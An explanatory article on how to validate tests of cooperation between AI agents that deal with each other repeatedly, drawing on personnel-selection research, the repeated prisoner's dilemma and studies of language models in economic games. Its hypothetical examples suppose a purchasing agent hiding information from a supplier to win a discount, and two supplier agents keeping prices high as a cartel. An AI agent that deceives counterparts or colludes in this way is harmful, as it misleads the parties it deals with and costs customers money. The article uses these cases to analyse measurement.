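# Immediate and long-run measures of cooperation between AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly

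## Checking a test of cooperation against later outcomes

An AI agent is an AI model that acts for a person or an organisation, with instructions, a memory and software tools. Some agents now shop, negotiate and place orders, and the other party to the deal, the counterpart, may also be an AI agent. Many of these dealings repeat. For example, a firm that buys packaging every month tends to use the same supplier, so if both firms leave the work to agents, the same two agents meet repeatedly.

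Cooperation between agents that deal with each other repeatedly means giving something up for a joint benefit, for instance by sharing accurate information that the other side could exploit, or by keeping to terms that have become inconvenient. Observers can see immediately whether the two agents reached a deal and how much each gained. A reputation, a renewed contract or a run of retaliation may take months or years to appear. Immediate and long-run measures can rank the same agents differently, and whoever has to choose or train an agent must then decide which ranking to trust. Personnel psychologists, who study how employers select staff, have argued over a version of this problem for about a century, and their vocabulary fits it well.

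### What it means to validate a test

Employers test applicants because they cannot watch them do the job first. Validating a test means checking whether its scores are related to performance on the job. A US Department of Labor guide for employers gives the example of millwrights, who service the machines in a mill. The employer gives its millwrights a test of mechanical skill and records how well each one services the machines. The test score is the predictor, the record of work is the criterion, and the correlation between them, *r*, is the validity coefficient. It is 1 if the two rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if the scores don't help predict performance, and negative if high scorers tend to do worse.

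The Department of Labor puts the coefficient for a typical single test between .21 and .35, calls anything above .35 "very beneficial", and notes that coefficients rarely exceed .40. Squaring the coefficient gives the share of the variation in performance that goes along with the test score, which is 9 per cent for a test with *r* = .30.

For AI agents, the predictor is an agent's score on a test of cooperation, the criterion is some later outcome of its dealings, and the validity coefficient is the correlation between the two across all the agents tested. Reliability, which means that a test gives the same score when repeated, is easier to achieve with AI agents because a tester can run the same agent hundreds of times until the average settles. But a reliable test is not necessarily valid, since its scores may not predict any outcome that people care about.

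The harder part is choosing the later outcome to check against, known as the criterion. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes validation as straightforward "given an adequate criterion measure", but concedes that this phrase assumes away the whole "criterion problem". The Department of Labor warns that a test that predicts a worker's technical skill may not predict leadership or absenteeism. A predictor may also improve outcomes in one part of an organisation and harm them in another, according to *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), teaching material from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology. A test's validity therefore has to be judged against a specified outcome.

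In a predictive study, researchers give the test now and collect the outcome data later. In a concurrent study, they collect both at once, usually from people already in the job. In 2022, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the existing meta-analyses of hiring tests, which pool the results of many studies. They estimated that about 80 per cent of the pooled studies were concurrent, so even for human workers, most of the evidence does not compare test results with later outcomes.

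### Forty-one models, six games and a science report

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) did a study of this kind on AI models in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, each play six games from behavioural economics. By default, each game had ten players in two groups of five and lasted five rounds. The researchers ran each game fifty times per model.

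In the weakest-link game, each player picks an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone picked, minus its own, so high effort is worthwhile only if everyone makes it. In the common-pool game, each player may take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and the game triples whatever remains and divides it among all ten players. In a second version, a player can spend one token to fine a member of its own group two tokens for taking too much. In the collective-risk game, the players must together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings. In the public goods game, each player divides ten tokens between itself, its group and everyone. In the O-ring game, players draw units from a shared pool to improve the quality of their own work. A team's output is the product of its members' qualities, so if any member's quality is zero, the output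 is zero.

The predictors were a model's average moves in the six games, which together made up its "cooperative profile". To measure later outcomes, Kumar and colleagues had agents running the same models analyse a synthetic dataset with known right answers (interacting animal populations, for example, or faults in industrial sensors) and write a scientific report on it. Four teams of two or three agents worked in sequence on data, modelling, evaluation and writing, and shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10. The researchers ran 17,388 of these projects under 3,473 combinations of model and conditions. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, and the analysis puts these grades on a scale from 0 to 1.

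The table shows the change in each grade associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in a game score, after Kumar and colleagues controlled for the other five games, model size, benchmark results and project conditions.

| Behaviour in the games | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More effort in the weakest-link game | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Larger withdrawals in the O-ring game | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
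| Taking more from the common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be zero) |
| Taking more from the pool despite possible punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Giving more to the group in the public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Paying in more in the collective-risk game | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |

Only the O-ring row has the same clear sign in every column. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but those reports were less complete and of lower quality. Generosity in the public goods game was associated with higher quality but lower accuracy and completeness.

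A coefficient of 0.651 on a scale that runs only from 0 to 1 can't be interpreted on its own. The coefficient for a nearly identical game is −0.520, and large opposite coefficients are expected when two predictors overlap heavily. When Kumar and colleagues fitted the games first and the reports afterwards, the pair shrank to 0.418 and −0.261. The O-ring result is steadier, but its meaning is less clear than its sign, because Kumar and colleagues treat large withdrawals as overuse of a shared resource in one place and as pulling out of the joint effort in another. Under the game's rules, if all ten players draw 6 units, each team produces about 54, just above the 50 it needs. If they draw less, the team falls short, and if they draw more, the extra is wasted, so a model's average withdrawal can be too low or too high.

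These are regression coefficients, so they can't be compared directly with the .21 to .35 of hiring tests. The full statistical model, which included benchmarks and project conditions, accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in accuracy, 53 per cent in quality and 29 per cent in completeness. The grades are also imprecise. Two human experts marked 50 of the reports, and the AI judge's scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.68 to 0.82 of a point on a five-point scale. Random error of that size averages out over thousands of reports, but a consistent bias in the judge would not.

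One pass through all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single science project, and about twenty passes were enough to estimate a model's scores reliably. The games would save even more time if they could replace waiting a year for an outcome, but nobody has yet shown that they predict outcomes of that kind. They were checked against the report at the end of one task. The only consequence of poor work was that a later team could demand that an earlier team redo it. No team carried a grievance into the next project or declined to work with a partner that had let it down.

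### The prisoner's dilemma and the chance of another deal

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma as the simplest model of a deal in which each side can exploit the other. It helps show what changes when the same parties meet again. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table lists the agent's payoff first and its counterpart's second.

| | Counterpart cooperates | Counterpart defects |
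|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Agent defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the counterpart cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the counterpart defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, but two players who both defect get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) notes that some theorists also require the payoff for mutual cooperation to be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here that average is 2.5, so two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

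Researchers have studied repeated play from the beginning. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, separated a series with a known last round from one with no fixed end, which matters because nobody can punish a defection in a known last round. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 AI models on several games, including this one with these payoffs, and told them in advance how many rounds they would play. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9 per cent of first rounds, stayed above 54 per cent through the ninth and dropped to zero in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 per cent of the time in the tenth. Affonso ran only one trial per pairing for these larger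 models, so the percentages are imprecise, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

Business relationships seldom have an announced last round. They are better described by a continuation probability *w*, the chance after each deal that the same two parties will deal again. Nash had observed that an open-ended series amounts to one with a fixed chance of stopping, and Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, later based their account of reciprocity on pairs that meet again with a fixed probability. The expected number of deals, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *w*), or two at *w* = 0.5 and ten at *w* = 0.9.

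How high must *w* be before cooperating pays? Take the harshest counterpart, one that cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy GRIM. An agent that always cooperates with it expects

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

An agent that defects straight away gets 5 once and 1 in every later deal, because after that its best reply to permanent defection is to defect as well:

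5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Cooperating does at least as well when 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying through by (1 − *w*) leaves 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is what the agent gains by defecting once, and the denominator is the difference between the payoff for exploiting a counterpart and the payoff for mutual defection. At *w* = 0.5, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14, while at 0.25, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 5.33. When *w* is above one half, waiting a few deals before defecting does not make defection the better choice, because the agent faces the same comparison at whichever deal it picks.

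The derivation assumes that the counterpart notices a defection before the next deal. If the counterpart takes longer to notice, the threshold is higher. The payoffs in the first deal don't depend on *w*. The defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 3 whether the relationship will last twenty years or end that afternoon, so a measurement after one deal can't distinguish between these situations.

### Two purchasing agents and one supplier

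To illustrate what is at stake, Affonso describes a firm that uses GPT-4o Mini as its procurement agent, likes how cooperatively it deals, and upgrades to GPT-5 Mini expecting the same. In the tests, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 per cent of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3 per cent. These rates alone don't show how soon the firm would notice the change, or whether it would notice a loss or a gain.

In a hypothetical case, two purchasing agents, A and B, work for different firms and buy from the same supplier agent every month. Agent A tells the supplier what it needs to know, such as that A expects to order less, and keeps to the terms it agreed. Agent B hides an expected fall in its orders and collects a volume discount that those orders will not justify. Each month's deal has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. The supplier cooperates with both agents at first. A earns 3 every month.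 B earns 5 a month until the supplier finds out and begins to defect in return, and 1 a month after that.

After the first month, B leads A by 5 to 3. If the relationships last, A's total passes B's in a later month. How soon depends on how long the supplier takes to realize what B is doing.

Now suppose that both agents had taken a test of cooperation beforehand and that A had scored higher. The test would appear to rank them in the wrong order if checked against the first month's gains, when the low scorer earned more, but in the right order if checked against their total gains after a long enough run. With forty agents of these two kinds, the validity coefficient would start below zero and end above it, even though the test scores stayed the same. Personnel psychologists classify criteria by how soon they are available and how close they are to the final goal, but this classification doesn't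 determine the month at which to compare the two agents.

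## Immediate, intermediate and ultimate criteria

That classification dates from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Forces had to decide which recruits to train as pilots, navigators, bombardiers and gunners. Its Aviation Psychology Program, where Robert Thorndike worked, developed the selection tests. The psychologists found that the hardest part was getting a satisfactory criterion, and they sorted the possible criteria into three ranks.

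The ultimate criterion is the final goal of selection or training. For bombardiers, it was to drop every bomb in combat as precisely as possible on the designated target. For gunners, it might have been to score as many hits as possible on attacking fighters. But bombardiers also had to fire a gun, and gunners had to help the crew identify targets, so a complete ultimate criterion usually has several parts.

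The immediate criterion is the measure that becomes available first. For a pilot, it was whether he passed or failed primary flying school. Intermediate criteria, such as graduation from advanced training or a score in aerial gunnery, arrive later but still fall short of the final goal. The psychologists also counted ratings by superior officers as intermediate, even ratings made in a combat theatre, because the air force wanted a man to fight well and a rating was only someone's opinion of how he fought.

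### Settling the final goal

No experiment can show that an ultimate criterion is the right one. To test it, a researcher would have to correlate it with some better standard, which would then be the ultimate criterion. People therefore have to settle the final goal by argument. The wartime psychologists expected this to be easy for some jobs and long and painful for others.

The final outcome is also hard to observe. Men reached combat long after they took the tests. The psychologists reached the combat theatres only late in the war, and the records they found there were incomplete and followed no common format. In most of its work, the programme had to validate tests against immediate and intermediate criteria that nobody had compared with performance in combat. Thorndike restated the idea in a 1949 book. *An Empirical Investigation of Criterion Development* (Dailey, 1990) summarises the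 book's ultimate criterion as the most abstract level of description, covering everything that ultimately defines success on the job. Brown's textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* quotes Thorndike's remark that the ultimate criterion is "very complex and never completely accessible".

### Relevance, reliability and bias

Researchers who can't observe the final outcome need a substitute measure, and the wartime psychologists required it to be relevant, reliable and free from bias.

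A substitute is relevant to the extent that it requires the same knowledge, skills and aptitudes as the final task. Brown expresses relevance as the share of variation in the ultimate criterion that the substitute accounts for, so a substitute that correlates 0.6 with the ultimate criterion has a relevance of 36 per cent.

The psychologists illustrated low relevance with a vocabulary test that predicts grades in gunnery school but is useless for choosing combat gunners. This can happen if the grades reflect book learning as well as shooting. Suppose grades correlate 0.6 with shooting and 0.8 with book learning, and the two skills are unrelated. A vocabulary test that correlates 0.625 with book learning and zero with shooting will then correlate 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 with grades. An employer would be pleased with a validity coefficient of 0.5, but the air force would get no better gunners by using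 the test. Psychologists call the influence of book learning on the grades "contamination". The opposite fault, leaving out something that belongs in the criterion, is called "deficiency".

The programme compared bombardiers' average errors on different training missions and found a median reliability across classes of only 0.08. Unreliability in a criterion multiplies every correlation with it by the square root of the reliability, here about 0.28, so a test that correlates 0.5 with bombing skill would appear to correlate only 0.14. Researchers can make up for this by testing more men. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, points out that, in a large enough sample, an unreliable criterion leads to the same choice of tests as a reliable criterion of the same performance. An irrelevant criterion leads to the wrong choice however large the sample.

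Bombing scores were unreliable partly because they depended as much on the pilot as on the bombardier. Scores were somewhat steadier when a crew stayed together, but then nobody could tell whose skill they measured. The psychologists' remedy was to rotate men between crews. A negotiated price also depends on two parties, so a tester has to pair each AI agent with many counterparts. This is simple for single deals, but for long relationships the tester has to start many copies of the agent, each with a different counterpart, and keep every pair together.

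Bias arises when people judge different groups by different standards. For example, one flying school may have a stricter standard than another and fail more students. If both schools have the same mix of test scores, this only slightly weakens the correlation between scores and passing. But if the stricter school is also trying out a new training method, its higher failure rate will look like an effect of the method. Raters can also be wrong about their own standards. Instructors who rated aircraft commanders on about ten traits ranked likeableness as the least important, but it correlated more strongly with their overall ratings than any other trait.

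SIOP warns that a supervisor who knows an employee's test score may let it influence the rating that researchers later use to validate the test. Similarly, if a tester published AI agents' cooperation scores, counterparts might trust the high scorers more and renew their contracts more readily. The scores would then seem to have predicted renewals that they had helped to cause.

### Validity does not pass down the chain

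Suppose a test correlates 0.5 with an immediate criterion, and the immediate criterion correlates 0.6 with the ultimate one. The test's correlation with the ultimate criterion could then be anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.99, so we can't assume it is 0.3, the product of the two correlations.

To see why, put all three measures on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the test's correlation with the immediate criterion *a* and the immediate criterion's correlation with the ultimate one *b*. The test score then consists of *a* times the immediate criterion plus a remainder, whose standard deviation is √(1 − *a*²). In the same way, the ultimate criterion consists of *b* times the immediate criterion plus a remainder with a standard deviation of √(1 − *b*²). If the two remainders correlate with each other at *c*, the test's correlation with the ultimate criterion is

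*r* = *ab* + *c*√((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

The values of *a* and *b* do not determine *c*, which can take any value from −1 to 1. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.6, the formula becomes 0.30 + 0.69*c*, which gives the range above. Multiplying *a* by *b* means assuming that *c* is zero. If *c* is −0.43, the test has no validity, as with the vocabulary test, which has these values of *a* and *b*.

The test's correlation with the ultimate criterion is certain to be positive only if *a*² + *b*² is greater than 1. This means *b* has to exceed 0.87 when *a* is 0.5, and 0.94 when *a* is 0.35, the level above which the Department of Labor calls a hiring test very beneficial. Different measures of job performance rarely agree that closely. Brown cites a 1995 meta-analysis by Bommer and colleagues in which objective measures, such as output, had a corrected correlation of only 0.389 with subjective ones,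 such as supervisors' ratings. If a test correlates 0.3 with ratings, and ratings correlate 0.389 with output, the test's correlation with output could be anywhere from −0.76 to just under 1.

The extremes need remainders that are almost perfectly related, which is unlikely. But with cooperation there is reason to expect *c* to be well away from zero. If the immediate criterion is gain in the first deal and the ultimate criterion is gain over the whole relationship, the part of the long-run gain that the first deal does not predict depends largely on how the counterpart responds later. A cooperative agent gives the counterpart less cause to retaliate, so *c* is probably positive for a test of cooperation. If high scorers earn slightly less in the first deal (*a* = −0.2), *b* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.4, the test correlates 0.19 with the long-run gain, although a tester who looked only at first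 deals would conclude that cooperation reduces an agent's gain. For a test that rewards hard bargaining, *c* is probably negative, and the test would look better after one deal than it is.

### A candidate ultimate criterion for cooperation

One candidate is the total value that a relationship produces over its life, with later deals discounted:

*V* = *v*₀ + *dv*₁ + *d*²*v*₂ + … ,

where *v*₀ is the value of the first deal, *v*₁ that of the next, and so on until the relationship ends. The discount factor *d* is how much a gain in the next deal is worth compared with the same gain now. Anyone who uses this sum has to decide whose value counts, over what period, how heavily to discount, and whether to include people outside the relationship.

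The earlier example of the two purchasing agents shows how much these decisions matter. Suppose the supplier takes three months to find out that agent B is misleading it. During those months, B earns 5 a month and the supplier earns nothing. After that, they each earn 1 a month. The honest agent A and the supplier each earn 3 a month throughout.

| Version of the criterion | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
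| Buyer's gain, first month | 3 | 5 |
| Buyer's gain, first three months | 9 | 15 |
| Buyer's gain, twelve months | 36 | 24 |
| Buyer's and supplier's gain, first month | 6 | 5 |
| Buyer's and supplier's gain, twelve months | 72 | 33 |
| Buyer's gain, no fixed end, *d* = 0.7 | 10 | 12.1 |
| Buyer's gain, no fixed end, *d* = 0.99 | 300 | 111.9 |

If the supplier's gain counts as much as the buyer's, A is ahead from the first month, and early and late results no longer conflict. But few buyers would accept this version, because the joint total doesn't depend on how the gain is divided. A buyer's agent that let the supplier exploit it would earn 0 while the supplier earned 5, the same total as B and its supplier. A firm paying for an agent will probably count its own gain and care about the supplier's only as far as it affects later deals. A public body that sets standards for agents has more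 reason to count both.

Choosing the period also takes judgement, partly because the relationship between two firms can outlast the agents that conduct it. If a firm replaces its agent with a newer model every year, a sum that stops at the replacement will favour an agent that starts to mislead the supplier in its last few months, even though this would harm the firm and the next agent.

In this example, A comes out ahead when the monthly discount factor, *d*, is above 0.79. An interest rate of 10 per cent a year corresponds to a *d* of 0.992, so ordinary financial discounting would never put B ahead. The chance that the relationship ends has a much larger effect. In an expected total, each further deal is also multiplied by the continuation probability, *w*. If the dealings have a one-in-four chance of stopping each month for unrelated reasons, the combined factor is 0.75 × 0.992 = 0.74,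 which is below 0.79, so B is ahead again.

The most serious objection to the sum is that it can be high for a cartel. Suppose two suppliers' agents compete for the same customers every month. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. Two agents that keep the price high earn 3 each a month, instead of the 1 each they would earn by undercutting each other. They trust each other and may carry on for years, so a test of cooperation would give them the highest score. Together the suppliers gain 4 a month, but their customers lose more than 4, because they pay higher prices and also go without some things they would have bought at the lower price. If the sum includes the customers' payoffs, it is lower under the cartel than under competition.

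One reply is to add a term for outsiders to every *v*, which would let a large enough gain for the two parties outweigh harm to everyone else. Another is to rule out certain kinds of agreement however much they produce, as US courts generally do with price-fixing. Both are hard to measure, because the two parties' gains appear in their accounts while the outsiders' losses are spread over people who may never learn of the agreement.

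### Where the observable outcomes stand

The sum also makes it easier to classify the outcomes a tester can observe, because each relates to a different part of the sum.

| Outcome | Rank | Part of the sum it bears on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Immediate | Whether there is a first deal | Refusing bad terms can be the right decision |
| Gain in a single deal | Immediate | Size of the first deal's value | The gain may reduce the value of later deals |
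| Retaliation | Intermediate | Size of later deals' value | A counterpart that has noticed nothing won't retaliate |
| Renewal | Intermediate | Number of deals | A counterpart with no alternative may renew anyway |
| Reputation | Intermediate | Deals with other counterparts | Other people's beliefs may be wrong or out of date |

Two agents that never agree can't have a lasting relationship, but an agent that turns down a bad price fails the agreement criterion because of its good judgement. Primary flying school worked much the same way. A man who failed there could never become a good combat pilot, but the school could also fail men who would have fought well.

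Gain in a single deal is easier to justify as a criterion than a gunnery-school grade, because the gain is part of the final goal. Its share of that goal depends on how much weight later deals get. If every deal brings the same gain and each is given 0.9 times the weight of the one before, the first makes up 10 per cent of the total. If each is given 0.5 times the weight of the one before, the first makes up half.

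Whether a criterion is immediate, intermediate or ultimate depends on how often the agents deal with each other as well as on the kind of outcome. Two agents that trade every hour could go through deception, discovery and retaliation in a day, while firms that sign a contract every three years might take a decade. Kumar and colleagues had 41 AI models write science reports, which count as an immediate criterion on any of these timescales because the teams' work ended with the report.

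### "Criteria for what?"

In 1965 the psychologist S. R. Wallace asked, "Criteria for what?" The question challenges any search for the one correct criterion, because a measure can only be good for some purpose. A firm that wants to avoid agents that ruin relationships only needs a criterion that separates bad agents from acceptable ones, while a firm looking for the best agent only needs one that separates good agents from excellent ones.

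Gottfredson calls the question a useful guide but adds that researchers who want to know how to validate a criterion will find little else in the literature. A deeper difficulty, she argues, is that researchers can check a test against job performance but generally have no empirical standard for checking their measure of job performance. In practice, according to *Criterion Measurement and Personnel Judgments* (1961), a psychologist starts with an idea of the problem, forms a "fuzzy concept of an ultimate criterion" and then looks for data.

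The ultimate criterion can be useful even though it is unobservable and people disagree about it. Dailey accepts that it does not exist in any empirical sense, but argues that it makes researchers work out what their measure is supposed to represent. For cooperation, the discounted sum serves this purpose. Two managers who disagree about agent B can use it to find out whether they differ over the supplier's share, the discount rate or how long they expect the relationship to last.

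Gottfredson argues that researchers can make a reasoned case for a criterion's relevance if they have a clear goal, evidence of what the measure captures, and an explicit theory of how the measured performance affects the goal. For a purchasing agent, the goal might be the lowest total cost of packaging over five years. A low price in the first deal may reflect skill at finding terms that suit both sides, or it may reflect deception, and researchers would have to separate the two. They would then need to explain how deception raises later costs, for instance because the supplier starts to pad its quotes. Researchers can test each of these steps even when they can't observe the five-year cost.

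Another answer is to use several imperfect measures together. Inn, Hulin and Tucker recommend measures with unrelated errors, and treat job performance as the whole network of relationships among them. Such measures are hard to find. Gottfredson notes that two criteria may correlate highly because the same thing contaminates both. The price an agent obtains, the number of concessions it wins and its owner's satisfaction may all rise when it hides information, and their agreement would then be no evidence in the agent's favour. A rating by the supplier some months later would be more informative, because deception would tend to lower it.

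Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, reviewed 75 years of this debate and found that the field had moved from prediction for its own sake towards validating the criteria themselves, and that it increasingly recognised that people judge performance by competing values. More data won't settle a conflict of values, because a buyer, its supplier and a competition authority could agree on every fact about an agent and still rank it differently.

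Any single score for cooperation would depend on how its parts were weighted. Dailey combined five measures of job success using different sets of weights, and the resulting composite scores differed both statistically and in meaning. A tester can avoid imposing its own weights by reporting the buyer's gain, the supplier's gain and the effect on outsiders separately for each month.

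## Whether early prediction holds up over time

Monthly figures also show whether a test that predicts an agent's first few results still predicts its later ones. Psychologists have argued about the same question in human workers since the 1950s. In *Dimensional Problems of Criteria*, Ghiselli (1956) objected to judging a selection test by its correlation with a single measure of performance, partly because performance changes over time. Psychologists now call such changing measures dynamic criteria.

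In 1960 Ghiselli and Haire followed newly hired taxi drivers through their first months of work. The drivers' takings rose with experience, and most of the tests that predicted takings at the start did not predict them later. A company that validated its tests in the first few weeks would have kept some that were poor predictors of experienced drivers' takings.

Taxi drivers work different streets and hours, which might explain some of the change. Inn and colleagues studied a more uniform group, 184 airline reservations agents who all did the same job and took calls that the system assigned automatically. They tracked 11 measures for each agent, such as revenue per shift and lateness, for five consecutive months, and found that performance over the months did not reduce to a single underlying factor. They also showed how a combined score can hide a change. An employee who scores 5 for quality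 and 1 for quantity, and later the reverse, gets a total of 6 both times.

### Average, rank order and validity

In 1985 Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander re-examined the evidence and distinguished three meanings of "dynamic criteria": changes in a group's average performance, in the rank order of its members, or in the validity of a test. *The Estimation of Incremental Validity in an Employment Setting* (Peterson, Hanson and Wolfe, 1996), a review for the US Navy, describes these three meanings.

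All three happen in the example of the forty purchasing agents if half are like the honest agent A, half are like agent B, and the suppliers take three months to find out about the B agents. The average gain falls from 4 in the first month to 2 in the fourth. In the fourth month, the B agents gain less than the A agents, and the validity of the cooperation test changes from negative to positive.

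The three changes can also happen separately. If a rise in the price of packaging cost every buyer 1 a month, the average would fall, but the rank order and the validity would stay the same. If agents with equal test scores swapped places, the rank order would change without affecting the validity. Someone choosing between agents can mostly ignore the average, since a change that affects all of them equally doesn't alter the choice.

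Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander reanalysed the research and concluded that the evidence for changes in validity or rank order was weak. They attributed the apparent changes mainly to two statistical artefacts. The first was restriction of range. If practice brings nearly every worker up to the same high standard, performance varies little between workers, and any test's correlation with it falls. The second, which they called "temporal unreliability", was that performance measured at one time agrees imperfectly with performance measured at another.

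In 1989, Austin, Humphreys and Hulin replied that "temporal unreliability" only renames the thing that needs explaining. They also objected that Barrett and his colleagues had compared correlations two at a time, with tests too weak to detect most real changes. A rough calculation supports this second objection. Suppose a study follows 100 workers whose performance in two periods correlates 0.7, and a test's true validity for predicting performance falls from 0.40 to 0.30. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the study would detect the fall only a little more than a quarter of the time, so a reviewer who counted significant differences would record most such studies as showing no change. Barrett and Alexander published a rejoinder, and the debate then turned to a larger collection of studies.

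### Seventy-seven sequences

Hulin, Henry and Noon (1990) assembled that collection in *Adding a Dimension*. They found 41 articles that followed the same people over time and reported at least three correlations each, which gave 77 sequences of correlations. In 54 of these, a test predicted performance at successive points. In the other 23, researchers measured the same performance or ability repeatedly. The prediction studies lasted from eight minutes to nearly 22 years, and the others up to 60 years. The people studied included trainee pilots, students and professional baseball players.

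Hulin and colleagues fitted a straight line to each sequence and took the difference between its two ends as the change in validity. Validity fell in 44 of the 54 prediction sequences, compared with about 27 expected by chance, and in all of the other 23 sequences. The average fall in the prediction sequences was 0.15, about half the initial validity of a typical hiring test (0.21 to 0.35).

They then corrected for the artefacts that Barrett, Caldwell and Alexander had blamed for the falls. For restriction of range, they adjusted each coefficient to the average spread of performance across the sequence. For unreliability, they divided each coefficient by the square root of the reliability of the performance measure. The corrections should have made the falls smaller if the artefacts had caused them, but 12 of the 14 sequences with enough data for both corrections showed a steeper fall. The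 median fall in the corrected sequences was 0.29 and the mean 0.60.

These corrected figures are much weaker evidence than the count of 44 in 54, for several reasons.

- None of the sequences in which validity rose had the data needed for either correction. The corrected average therefore comes entirely from sequences in which validity fell.
- In about 90 per cent of cases the original studies gave no reliabilities, so Hulin and colleagues used the correlation between neighbouring periods instead. This correlation is low if the measure is noisy, but also if people really change places. Suppose validity falls from 0.40 to 0.30, and the neighbouring correlations are 0.64 early on and 0.81 later. The corrected coefficients are 0.50 and 0.33, so a fall of 0.10 becomes 0.17. If people were simply changing places faster while they learned, much of the increase comes from the method.
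- One corrected fall was 1.21, which would take a test from almost perfect prediction to predicting the reverse.
- Hulin and colleagues preferred a mean of 0.45, which they got by leaving out the largest fall (1.21) and the smallest (0.10). But fourteen falls with a mean of 0.60 add up to 8.4, and taking out those two leaves a mean of 0.59. Either the averages cover different sets of sequences or one of them is wrong.

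So the direction of the trend is much better established than its size, and the uncorrected 0.15 is the safer number to carry away.

Early predictions don't always weaken over time. In data from more than twenty law schools, the admission test predicted grades less well with each year of study, while undergraduate grades predicted them as well in the third year as in the first. Both were compared with the same law-school grades, so a fault in those grades can't explain why only the test became less predictive. Hulin and colleagues saw no obvious explanation. Undergraduate grades may reflect how a student works over several years, which a single test can't measure. If so, a record of an agent's past dealings might stay predictive for longer than its score in a short game, though that is a guess from one exception.

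Barrett, Alexander and Doverspike (1992), in *The Implications For Personnel-Selection Of Apparent Declines In Predictive Validities Over Time*, replied that few of the studies were field studies in which a test predicted job performance. They considered the 23 sequences of repeated measurements to be of limited relevance, and objected that the inclusion rules had left out a large body of personnel-selection data. Requiring three correlations per study makes sense for fitting a trend, but it excludes any study in which an employer measured performance only twice. The objection about field studies is the most damaging because, unlike most employees, a person tracking a moving dot for an hour is learning a new movement.

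In a field study from the same period, Deadrick and Madigan (1990) followed sewing-machine operators and found that cognitive ability became a better predictor of performance over time, while previous experience became a worse one. New operators who already know the machine start with an advantage, which shrinks as the others catch up. A firm that compared the two predictors in the first month and kept only the stronger one could have dropped the one that would predict better later.

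Steele-Johnson, Osburn and Pieper (2000), in *A Review and Extension of Current Models of Dynamic Criteria*, described a continuing debate over whether early prediction holds up over time, and so did Reeve and Bonaccio (2011), in *On the myth and the reality of the temporal validity degradation*. Sturman (2007), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Dynamic Performance Research*, considered it settled that job performance changes, but not whether anyone can predict how.

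### The simplex pattern

When researchers measure the same people many times, the correlations usually shrink as the measurements lie further apart. Neighbouring periods agree closely and distant ones agree less. Psychologists call this a simplex pattern. In an exact simplex, for any three periods *i*, *j* and *k* in order of time,

*r*ᵢₖ = *r*ᵢⱼ × *r*ⱼₖ.

If a person's standing in each quarter is 0.9 times their standing in the quarter before, plus new influences unrelated to their earlier standing, and adjacent quarters correlate 0.9, then the first and third quarters correlate 0.81. Once we know the second quarter, the first doesn't help predict the third. Real data fit this pattern only roughly, because measurement error lowers every correlation.

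Suppose a test has a validity of 0.40 for the first measured quarter. If the test is unrelated to the new influences, it keeps 90 per cent of its validity each quarter, so after eight quarters its validity is 0.40 × 0.9⁸ = 0.17.

Ackerman, who studies how people acquire skills, pointed out in 1989 that a simplex in performance doesn't by itself mean that a test must lose validity, because the test may be related to the new influences. The steady decline in the earlier formula for a chain of criteria follows from assuming that *c*, the correlation between the two remainders, is zero at every step. For a test of cooperation, *c* is probably positive, so the test's validity could start near or below zero and rise while counterparts were still learning whom they were dealing with.

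The decline may also stop. *The impact of job complexity and performance measurement on the temporal consistency* (2005), a meta-analysis of employee job performance, put the stability of performance over one year at between .67 and .85, depending on the type of job and the type of measure. The correlations fell as the interval lengthened but levelled off above zero, which suggests that only part of what makes one worker better than another fades. The table compares a test whose entire validity fades at 10 per cent a quarter with one that keeps half its validity while the other half fades at that rate.

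| Quarters after the first | All of the validity fades | Half of the validity lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

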